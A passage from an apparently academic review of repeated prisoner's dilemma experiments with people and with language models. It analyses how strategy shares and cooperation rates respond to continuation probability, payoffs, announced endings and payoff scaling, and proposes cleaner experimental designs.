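|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 1/2 | All beliefs | 92 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 32, δ = 3/4 | 0.81 | 65 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 40, δ = 1/2 | 0.72 | 78 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 48, δ = 1/2 | 0.38 | 53 | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R = 40, δ = 3/4 | 0.27 | 11 | 30 | 33 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 48, δ = 3/4 | 0.16 | 0 | 8 | 56 | 12 | 24 | 0 |

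Raising δ lowered the ALLD share by 27 percentage points when R was 32, by 67 points when R was 40 and by 53 points when R was 48. Self-interest predicts these declines, but it also predicts a larger decline at R = 48 than at R = 40. The difference between those two declines is only about one standard error.

Cooperating more as R rises is weaker evidence of self-interest than cooperating more as δ rises, because a player who cares partly about the other player would also respond to R. In a single round with a cooperator, the weight such a player must put on its partner's payoff to prefer cooperating falls from 0.90 at R = 32 to 0.06 at R = 48. δ does not affect the payoffs within a round.

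The experiment also provides evidence about which selfish calculation people make. The treatment with R = 48 and δ = 1/2 is 0.42 above its equilibrium threshold, and the one with R = 40 and δ = 3/4 is 0.35 above its own. The ALLD share was 53% in the first treatment and 11% in the second, where the basin of ALLD is smaller. If only the margin above the threshold mattered, people should have cooperated more in the first, so they seem to have taken the risk of being exploited into account.

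The estimates depend little on how the analyst models mistakes. When *Application* re-estimates the shares with a different tremble rate for each subject, the ALLD share changes by no more than about 3 points in any treatment. The division between TFT, GRIM and T2 is much less certain, with standard errors of up to 20 points in the two most cooperative treatments.

In the treatment with R = 40 and δ = 3/4, the estimated share of ALLC is 30%, but most of these subjects were probably conditional cooperators who met few defectors. Someone who follows a norm of cooperating whatever happens should play ALLC in any of the six treatments, and the share is 8% or less in the other five. Each treatment had different students, but all came from the same university, so their principles are unlikely to have differed this much.

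A player who wanted the highest combined payoff should also have cooperated when R was 32 and δ was 1/2, because nearly everyone defected in that game and cooperating with a defector raised the combined payoff by 12 points. The estimated ALLC share of zero is therefore evidence against both motives, but not against a norm of returning like for like, since players who follow that norm can look like ALLD players when they expect defection.

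Meeting the thresholds does not guarantee cooperation. Cooperation was risk dominant with R = 48 and δ = 1/2, yet about half of the subjects followed ALLD. Across the three risk-dominant treatments, cooperation ended lower than it began in three of nine sessions. Subjects were also 7 to 34 percentage points more likely, depending on the treatment, to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. Groups in the same game can therefore learn different expectations and settle on different strategies, so inferring a motive from one group per game is risky.

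### Separating motives from expectations

When δ rises, a selfish player cooperates more because future rounds are worth more. A reciprocator may also cooperate more, because it expects selfish partners to do so. The estimated strategy shares would move in the same direction in both cases. To separate the two motives, the experimenter has to see what a player does when it knows its partner's action and knows that no rounds will follow.

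Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated selfish from norm-driven cooperation by having players make separate choices for last rounds and other rounds. One player moved first, and the second mover chose separate replies to cooperation and defection for each type of round, making four choices in all. After both players had decided, they learned whether the round was the last, and the matching choices took effect.

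The second movers' choices reveal whether they cooperated only for the sake of the future:

| Second mover's choices | Share |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation, but not in the last round | 33% |
| Return cooperation, including in the last round | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 5% |
| Anything else | 13% |

The second row accounts for 57% of second movers' cooperative choices. These players didn't have to guess the first mover's action, so fear of defection can't explain why they stopped cooperating in the last round. Reuben and Suetens conclude that most cooperation in the experiment was strategic. Control groups that made their choices in the ordinary way cooperated at similar rates, so the unusual procedure probably didn't create the pattern.

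The evidence has two limits. Only 30 people acted as second movers in the main treatment, so the 6% corresponds to about two people. Also, with the payoffs used (T = 33, R = 22, P = 15 and S = 10), a second mover who returned cooperation in the last round gave up 11 points to give the partner 12, which raised the total by only one point, from 43 to 44. Someone could care a good deal about the partner and still defect. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a firm norm of returning cooperation than against moderate concern for others.

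In the same data, cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in rounds that continued. Reuben and Suetens attribute 19 points of this difference to first movers who expected the second mover to defect, and 14 points to second movers who had been cooperating strategically. An analyst who saw only the first movers' choices could not tell whether they were selfish or were reciprocators who expected defection.

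Strategic cooperation was also reasonable. Since δ was 0.60, just below the equilibrium threshold of 0.61, two players who knew each other to be selfish could not sustain cooperation. But under simple assumptions, a selfish second mover should cooperate until the last round if at least 2.8% of first movers are genuine reciprocators. A few norm-driven players can therefore make it worthwhile for many selfish players to cooperate.

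Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, consider whether people who return cooperation only while the game continues are making a mistake. This possibility affects how to interpret strategy shares, because a player who stops cooperating in the last round is responding to whether the game will continue, but may not have correctly calculated its own interest.

Another approach is to change the payoffs every round. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011), the computer drew a pair of payoffs each round that added up to a positive number, though one could be negative. Both players had to approve the pair, or both got nothing. Accepting a loss was therefore a favour to the other player, who might return it later.

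Three explanations for such favours make different predictions about when a player will accept a loss. An altruist accepts a larger loss if the partner gains more. A player who rewards past kindness accepts a larger loss if the partner has accepted losses before. A selfish player who expects favours in return accepts any loss below a fixed limit, whatever the partner gains, as long as both players have kept to the arrangement. This limit rises with δ and is zero if there are no future rounds.

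To measure kindness, the researchers scored a player 0.6 for accepting a loss of 60 points in a round and −0.4 for refusing it. Refusing a small loss therefore counted as less kind than refusing a large one. They then tested which factors predicted each subject's decisions, and classified 74% of the 132 subjects as strictly selfish, 19% as having some concern for others and 4% as responding to kindness. The journal version, *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014), keeps the conclusion that people mostly made sacrifices for selfish, forward-looking reasons, but adds that past kindness affects behaviour in "a more subtle way".

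Experimenters can also keep the later rounds but not tell players about them in advance. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, had people play a trust game twice. One group knew from the start that they would meet again, and the other did not. Only players who know about the second meeting can be kind in the first in order to benefit later, so the difference in first-meeting kindness between the groups measures strategic kindness. This design is easy to use with a language model, since the experimenter controls what the prompt says about later rounds.

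### Testing the method on a selfish learner

If the predictions for self-interest are right, a player built to be selfish should follow them. Blonski and colleagues had people play one another online and built a program that imitated their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to maximise its own payoff against this imitator. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, which put the equilibrium threshold at 0.375 and the risk-dominance threshold at 0.583. Other people played against the imitator or the selfish learner. In total, 1,847 people took part, and each played ten supergames knowing which kind of opponent they faced. The table shows the percentage of supergames in which each kind of player cooperated in the first round, excluding the first three supergames.

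| | δ = 0.40 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin of ALLD | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Selfish learner | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| People facing people | 41 | 53 | 77 |
| People facing the imitator | 26 | 30 | 65 |
| People facing the selfish learner | 10 | 8 | 57 |

The learner opened by cooperating only when cooperation was risk dominant, without being given that rule. Kasberger and colleagues likewise found that Q-learning agents trained on their own payoffs cooperate more as R and δ rise. Both results support using changes in δ to look for self-interest, at least in players that have learned from many games.

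People cooperated with each other more than self-interest can easily explain. When δ was 0.40, a selfish person needed to be at least 92% confident that the partner would play a strategy like GRIM to justify cooperating, yet 41% of people cooperated in the first round. Some may have followed a cooperative norm or cared about the other person, and others may not have worked out the incentives. Cooperation at the two lower values of δ declined over the ten supergames, which suggests that inexperience caused at least part of it.

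Blonski and colleagues count the rise from 41% to 53% as a departure from their theory, because both values of δ are below the risk-dominance threshold. But the basin of ALLD shrank from 0.92 to 0.56 between those two values, so if selfish people differ in how much they trust their partners, some of them should have switched away from ALLD.

The imitator program reproduced the choices of human players, so a selfish person with accurate beliefs should have played the same way against it as against a human. But people cooperated 11 to 23 percentage points less with it. One possible reason is that nobody received the program's earnings. The instructions didn't say so, but according to the researchers, participants usually assume it. Someone who cares about their partner's payoff has no reason to help a partner who can't benefit. People may also have held wrong beliefs about the program or disliked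 playing against a machine.

An experimenter could isolate concern for the partner's welfare by pairing the model with the same program twice and changing only whether the program's points go to a person or are thrown away. A model that cooperates out of this concern should cooperate less when the points are thrown away, while a model that cooperates out of self-interest or a norm that applies to any partner should cooperate equally in both versions.

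### When the shares do not move

Selfish players with extreme beliefs would keep the same strategy in most games, so shares that stay the same in every game are not enough to conclude that the players follow a norm. A selfish player who is 90% sure that partners play GRIM should cooperate in five of the six treatments of the 2011 experiment, because the basin of ALLD is at most 0.81 in those five. A selfish player who thinks the chance is 10% should defect in all six.

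The experimenter can control for optimism about the partner by including a game in which no belief about the partner makes cooperation profitable. A single round works, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. The treatment with R = 32 and δ = 1/2 is almost as good. In either game, a selfish optimist should switch to defection, while a player with an unconditional norm of cooperation should keep cooperating. The experimenter can control for pessimism by telling the player that its partner follows GRIM.

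Cooperation rates also stay flat when subjects don't pay attention to the incentives. In the first supergame of the 2011 experiment, raising δ from 1/2 to 3/4 did not increase opening cooperation at any value of R. It stayed at 34% when R was 32 and at 57% when R was 48, and fell from 54% to 37% when R was 40. An analyst who saw only this supergame might have concluded that a third to a half of the subjects cooperated on principle. But the subjects needed practice before the incentives affected their choices. Over all supergames, the same increase in δ raised opening cooperation from 10% to 26% when R was 32, from 19% to 61% when R was 40, and from 39% to 85% when R was 48.

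This is a serious problem for experiments on language models, since a fresh copy is always playing its first supergame. The experimenter can put a record of earlier supergames in the prompt, but that record will also affect what the model expects of its partner. The experimenter can also run the same games with an added instruction to maximise the model's own points. If the shares still don't move, the model is probably not using δ or the payoffs in its decisions, and its flat shares under the ordinary prompt aren't evidence about norms. If they do move, the model can respond to the incentives when told to, so inattention is a less likely explanation for the flat shares. The model may still ignore the incentives when the prompt doesn't draw attention to its payoff.

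Finally, the shares may seem constant across games because the estimates are too imprecise to show a change. The standard errors of the ALLD shares in the 2011 experiment were mostly between 7 and 12 points. If two shares are each estimated with a standard error of 10 points, a real difference of 20 points between them would usually not be statistically significant. A claim that shares did not change should therefore include a confidence interval for the difference. To show that a share near 50% changed by less than about 10 points, an experimenter needs at least 190 independent runs in each game, even if the data reveal every run's strategy perfectly. More runs are needed if some contain no defections, which is more likely in short supergames. Using the same scripted opponent in every game helps because differences in the histories then cannot explain differences in the shares.

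## How language models respond when the game changes

Several experiments have varied the length, ending or payoffs of the games that language models play. GPT-3.5 is the only model whose strategy shares have been estimated across different values of δ and R, and it hardly responded to either. The other experiments report cooperation rates, or how often a model cooperated after each outcome, and both measures can change while the model's strategy stays the same.

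### A game that is likely to end soon

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with 24 players, starting with two copies each of ten programmed strategies and two language models. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player played every other player, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The payoffs were the textbook 5, 3, 1 and 0. The chance that a match ended after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5. The prompt gave the chance of ending and told the model to maximise its total score.

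The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model cooperated, first overall and then after each outcome of the previous round.

| Model | Chance of ending | Overall | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 85.2 | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| | 25% | 76.8 | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
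| | 75% | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 87.6 | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| | 25% | 87.1 | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| | 75% | 95.7 | 100 | 16.7 | – | – |

Gemini clearly changed its strategy in the shortest games. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three-quarters of all decisions are opening moves. Even if all of Gemini's cooperation came in opening moves, it cooperated in only about 3% of them. It also kept defecting against opponents who had cooperated, which fits ALLD rather than suspicious tit-for-tat. Estimating the share of each strategy would have added little here.

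A self-interested player would make this change, but so would a player that returns like for like and expects others to defect in a short game. Gemini was also told to maximise its score. It could work out what a selfish player should do and do it, but it might have played differently without that instruction.

GPT-4o mini seems to have become more cooperative as matches got shorter, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play in the shortest ones as purely unconditional cooperation. But a player that never changed its strategy could also cooperate more in shorter matches, because it would have less time to retaliate. Suppose a tit-for-tat (TFT) player meets partners of whom 80% cooperate as long as it does and 20% always defect. It would cooperate in 82% of rounds if each round had a 10% chance of being the last, 85% with a 25% chance and 95% with a 75% chance.

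The model's few reactions to being exploited in the shortest games are also evidence against ALLC. It retaliated five times, and the 16.7% in the table implies that it had only six chances. To test whether its strategy changed at all, one could estimate a single set of shares for all three tournaments and compare the fit with that of separate shares for each.

Those retaliations are also hard to reconcile with concern for the total payoff. Defecting on a defector lowers the total by 3 points. Winning the partner over to cooperation would raise it by only 1 point a round, and on average only a third of a round remained. A norm of returning like for like explains the retaliations better, but the model may not have taken the chance of the game ending into account. In a coded sample of the models' written reasons from the shortest games, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 cases and GPT-4o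 mini in 3 of 10. GPT-4o mini may also have misunderstood its goal, since one of its explanations refers to "a higher total score for both players".

Conditional responses changed even when the game stayed the same. Another tournament also had a 10% chance of ending, but its opponents were three kinds of language model, a program that infers its opponent's strategy and one that plays at random. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 47% of the rounds in which only its opponent had defected, compared with 15.5% in the earlier tournament. A fixed rule that looks only at the previous round would have given the same rate in both. The model may have tolerated a first defection but not repeated ones, or some of its runs may have been much more forgiving than others. A candidate list that included lenient strategies such as TF2T could help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the rise from 15.5% to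 18.5% in the table is too small to count as a response to δ, especially since each tournament ran only once.

### Random and fixed endings of equal length

A random ending gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, and a known ending removes it. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared the two by repeating an experiment that Dal Bó ran with people in 2005. Some sessions had a random ending with δ at 0, 1/2 or 3/4. Others had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the random games. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. Four copies of each of six models played one another, with a prompt that described them as undergraduates earning money. The table gives cooperation rates as percentages.

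| | One round | δ = 0 | Two rounds | δ = 1/2 | Four rounds | δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 9 | 10 | 27 | 21 | 38 |
| Six models, average | 16 | 33 | 21 | 38 | 24 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 31 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 63 | 38 | 65 | 41 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 31 | 38 | 48 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 3 | 25 | 23 | 21 | 14 |
| o1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
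| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first two columns describe the same game, because a game with δ = 0 always ends after one round. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often in the version with δ = 0. Nearly all of that difference came from the two Claude models. The reported percentages correspond to 32 decisions per model, so Claude 3.5 cooperated 12 times under one description and all 32 times under the other. The other four models cooperated about 9% of the time on average under both descriptions.

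On average, the models cooperated 17 percentage points more in the random version than in the fixed-length version when there was only one round, 17 points more when the expected length was two rounds, and 14 points more when it was four. The prospect of further rounds therefore did not widen the gap. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models reacted to wording about the future. Each session also contained all three lengths, so experience in one part might have affected the next, although this did not produce a gap between the two one-round games when people played them.

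Claude 3.5 cooperated in 99% of rounds at δ = 3/4, a rare case in which a cooperation rate almost identifies a strategy. Most of its partners were other models, which cooperated in only 24% of rounds on average. A TFT or GRIM player would have retaliated often, so Claude 3.5 must have played something very close to ALLC. That would fit either a norm of always cooperating or a concern for the players' combined payoff, which cooperation raises in this game even when the partner defects. But it cooperated in only 25–38% of rounds when the prompt stated a fixed length, and neither objective predicts such a drop.

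Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the models are insensitive to δ, because the models' average cooperation fell only from 38.4% to 37.8% as δ rose from 1/2 to 3/4. But longer games can hide a response to δ. A TFT player who meets only ALLD players cooperates once per supergame, which is half of all rounds at δ = 1/2 and a quarter at δ = 3/4. GPT-4o's decline from 48% to 37% could have this cause even if it had become more willing to cooperate. Estimating strategy shares would correct for this, and comparing cooperation rates in the first round alone would be a good start.

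DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time, which fits self-interest in the one-round games. At δ = 3/4, defection fits self-interest only under some beliefs about what partners will play. A selfish player choosing between GRIM and ALLD should prefer GRIM if it expects more than 31% of partners to play GRIM and the rest to play ALLD.

### A known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives the broadest evidence on announced endings. Its 25 models played ten-round games and saw the current round number. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent for seven of the larger models, which played only against programmed opponents. The last two columns cover all rounds after the first.

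| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 56 | 57 | 93 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100 | 65 | 56 | 90 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 59 | 59 | 92 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 61 | 32 | 89 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 90 | 47 | 1 | 72 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 87 | 54 | 0 | 78 | 3 |
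| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 63 | 30 | 0 | 63 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a final-round cooperation rate of 57% for Anthropic's frontier models, but this describes only three of the four. Those three were probably less hesitant to cooperate than the figure suggests. Eight of the thirteen programs they faced in the prisoner's dilemma keep cooperating for as long as their partner does. If all eight also open with cooperation, a GRIM player that ignored the announced ending would cooperate with them in the last round, or 62% of the time. So 57% is about what one would expect from a model that cooperates with nearly all cooperators to the end and retaliates against the rest.

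On this reading, a motive of returning like for like best fits the three Claude models. In round 10, they seem neither to have defected on everyone, as self-interest predicts, nor to have cooperated with everyone, as an unconditional norm or concern for the total predicts at the standard payoffs. However, the paper acknowledges that they may have reciprocated out of habit, without thinking about the ending.

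Checking this would require separate round 10 cooperation rates for opponents who cooperated in round 9 and those who defected. The paper reports final-round rates for all opponents together and conditional rates for all rounds together, but its data are public, so anyone could calculate them. Strategy shares would also show whether Sonnet 4.5's drop from 61% to 32% came from some runs that always defect in the final round or from a single rule that defects then about half the time.

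Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% to zero in the last round, as self-interest predicts. The paper interprets this as building a reputation and then exploiting it. But the model may have defected only because it expected its partner to defect. An experimenter could rule this out by telling the model its partner's round 10 action before it chooses.

The switch also distorts the comparison of how models respond to their opponents' moves. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 78% of the time after an opponent cooperated, but that figure includes round 10, when it always defected. Assuming opponents cooperated as often in round 9 as in other rounds, the figure without round 10 is about 87%, so until then Gemini reciprocated nearly as reliably as the Claude models did.

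The study classifies the Gemini 3 models as close to GRIM and Claude Opus 4.6 as close to TFT because the Gemini models cooperated less often right after an opponent's defection. Both strategies defect at that point, so this rate cannot distinguish them. The contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 also rests on very few forgiving moves, 5 out of 181 for Gemini 3 Pro and 8 out of 179 for Opus 4.6.

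GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in both this experiment and the evolutionary tournaments. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate fell from 88% in the tournament with a 10% chance of ending to 50% with the announced ending, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 85% to 29%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the announced ending, because the opponents, the prompts and the mix of games also differed.

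### The same payoffs in different units

Han and colleagues changed only the size of the payoffs. Their game used penalties, with 0 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. They multiplied all four penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and kept the announced length at ten rounds. Five models each played against copies of themselves in five languages, for 10,000 games in total.

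This is the control described earlier, which should leave behaviour unchanged under all three motives. But every model changed its behaviour.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
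| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

The exception is a player who follows a norm only while the added penalty for doing so stays below a fixed limit. Such a player should cooperate less as the penalties are scaled up. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok did the opposite, cooperating least when the penalties were tiny. The largest changes came at or below the original scale, so unfamiliar decimals may partly explain the effect. Some of the translated prompts were also contradictory, giving payoffs as penalties but including an instruction to seek the highest reward. These contradictions cannot explain the whole effect, because four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

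The researchers also gave each player a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona. With larger penalties, this reversed for Claude and Gemini, but Qwen still cooperated 68 points more under the selfish persona. The scenario was a criminal interrogation, so the models might have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police. If so, the cooperative persona would push some of them towards defection, even though it seems to give them a motive to cooperate. Running the game without the interrogation story would test this guess.

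Han and colleagues compared each game with four strategies and used a trained classifier when the game did not exactly match just one of them. About 95% of the games they labelled tit-for-tat and 97% of those they labelled win-stay, lose-shift matched none of the four exactly, and they present the labels only as resemblances. With a mixture model, the poor fit could at least have shown up as a high error ("tremble") rate.

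Estimating the shares separately for each persona would also help interpret another result, that a model's own last action predicts its next one better than its partner's last action does. Suppose half of the runs follow ALLC and half follow ALLD. In the pooled data, cooperation always follows the model's own cooperation and never follows its own defection, although neither strategy depends on past actions. The data for each model combined runs with opposite personas, which could easily produce this pattern in Qwen. Separate estimates would show how much of the apparent persistence remains.

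### The comparison that is missing

Of the three motives, self-interest has the most direct support, mainly in Gemini models. Both a shorter future and a known last round moved their play in the direction that self-interest predicts. But the two changes were tested on different versions of Gemini, and nobody checked whether neutral changes to the same prompts would have moved play as far. The results for Claude 3.5 and Grok show that neutral changes can have very large effects.

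The evidence does much less to distinguish norms from concern for the two players' total. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* used four versions of the prisoner's dilemma that could help, but its final-round and conditional rates combine them with other games. The table shows how a player's cooperation changes that total in each version.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Cooperating with a cooperator | Cooperating with a defector |
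|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | +1 | +3 |
| 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | −1 | +5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | +2 | 0 |

The third version breaks the usual condition that 2R exceeds T + S. In its last round, a player who wants the highest combined score should defect on a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, the opposite of returning like for like. A selfish player should defect on both. The larger models played only one game per program in each version, so each model has only about thirteen final rounds per version, too few for a firm answer. To get one, an experimenter would need to run this version many more times and tell the model what its partner will do in the last round.

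Testing for self-interest still requires comparing the effect of changing δ with the effect of a change that should not matter, in the same model and with the same prompt. An experimenter could use the textbook payoffs with δ at 0.25 and 0.9, present them both unchanged and multiplied by ten, and run each version with and without an instruction to maximise the model's own points. Opening moves would be enough for a first test, because they do not depend on the partner's play. Collecting 200 replies in each of the eight conditions would take 1,600 replies per model. If changing δ affects opening moves much more than multiplying the payoffs does, even without the instruction, the case for self-interest becomes considerably stronger. Full supergames with scripted defections can then show which strategies account for the change.
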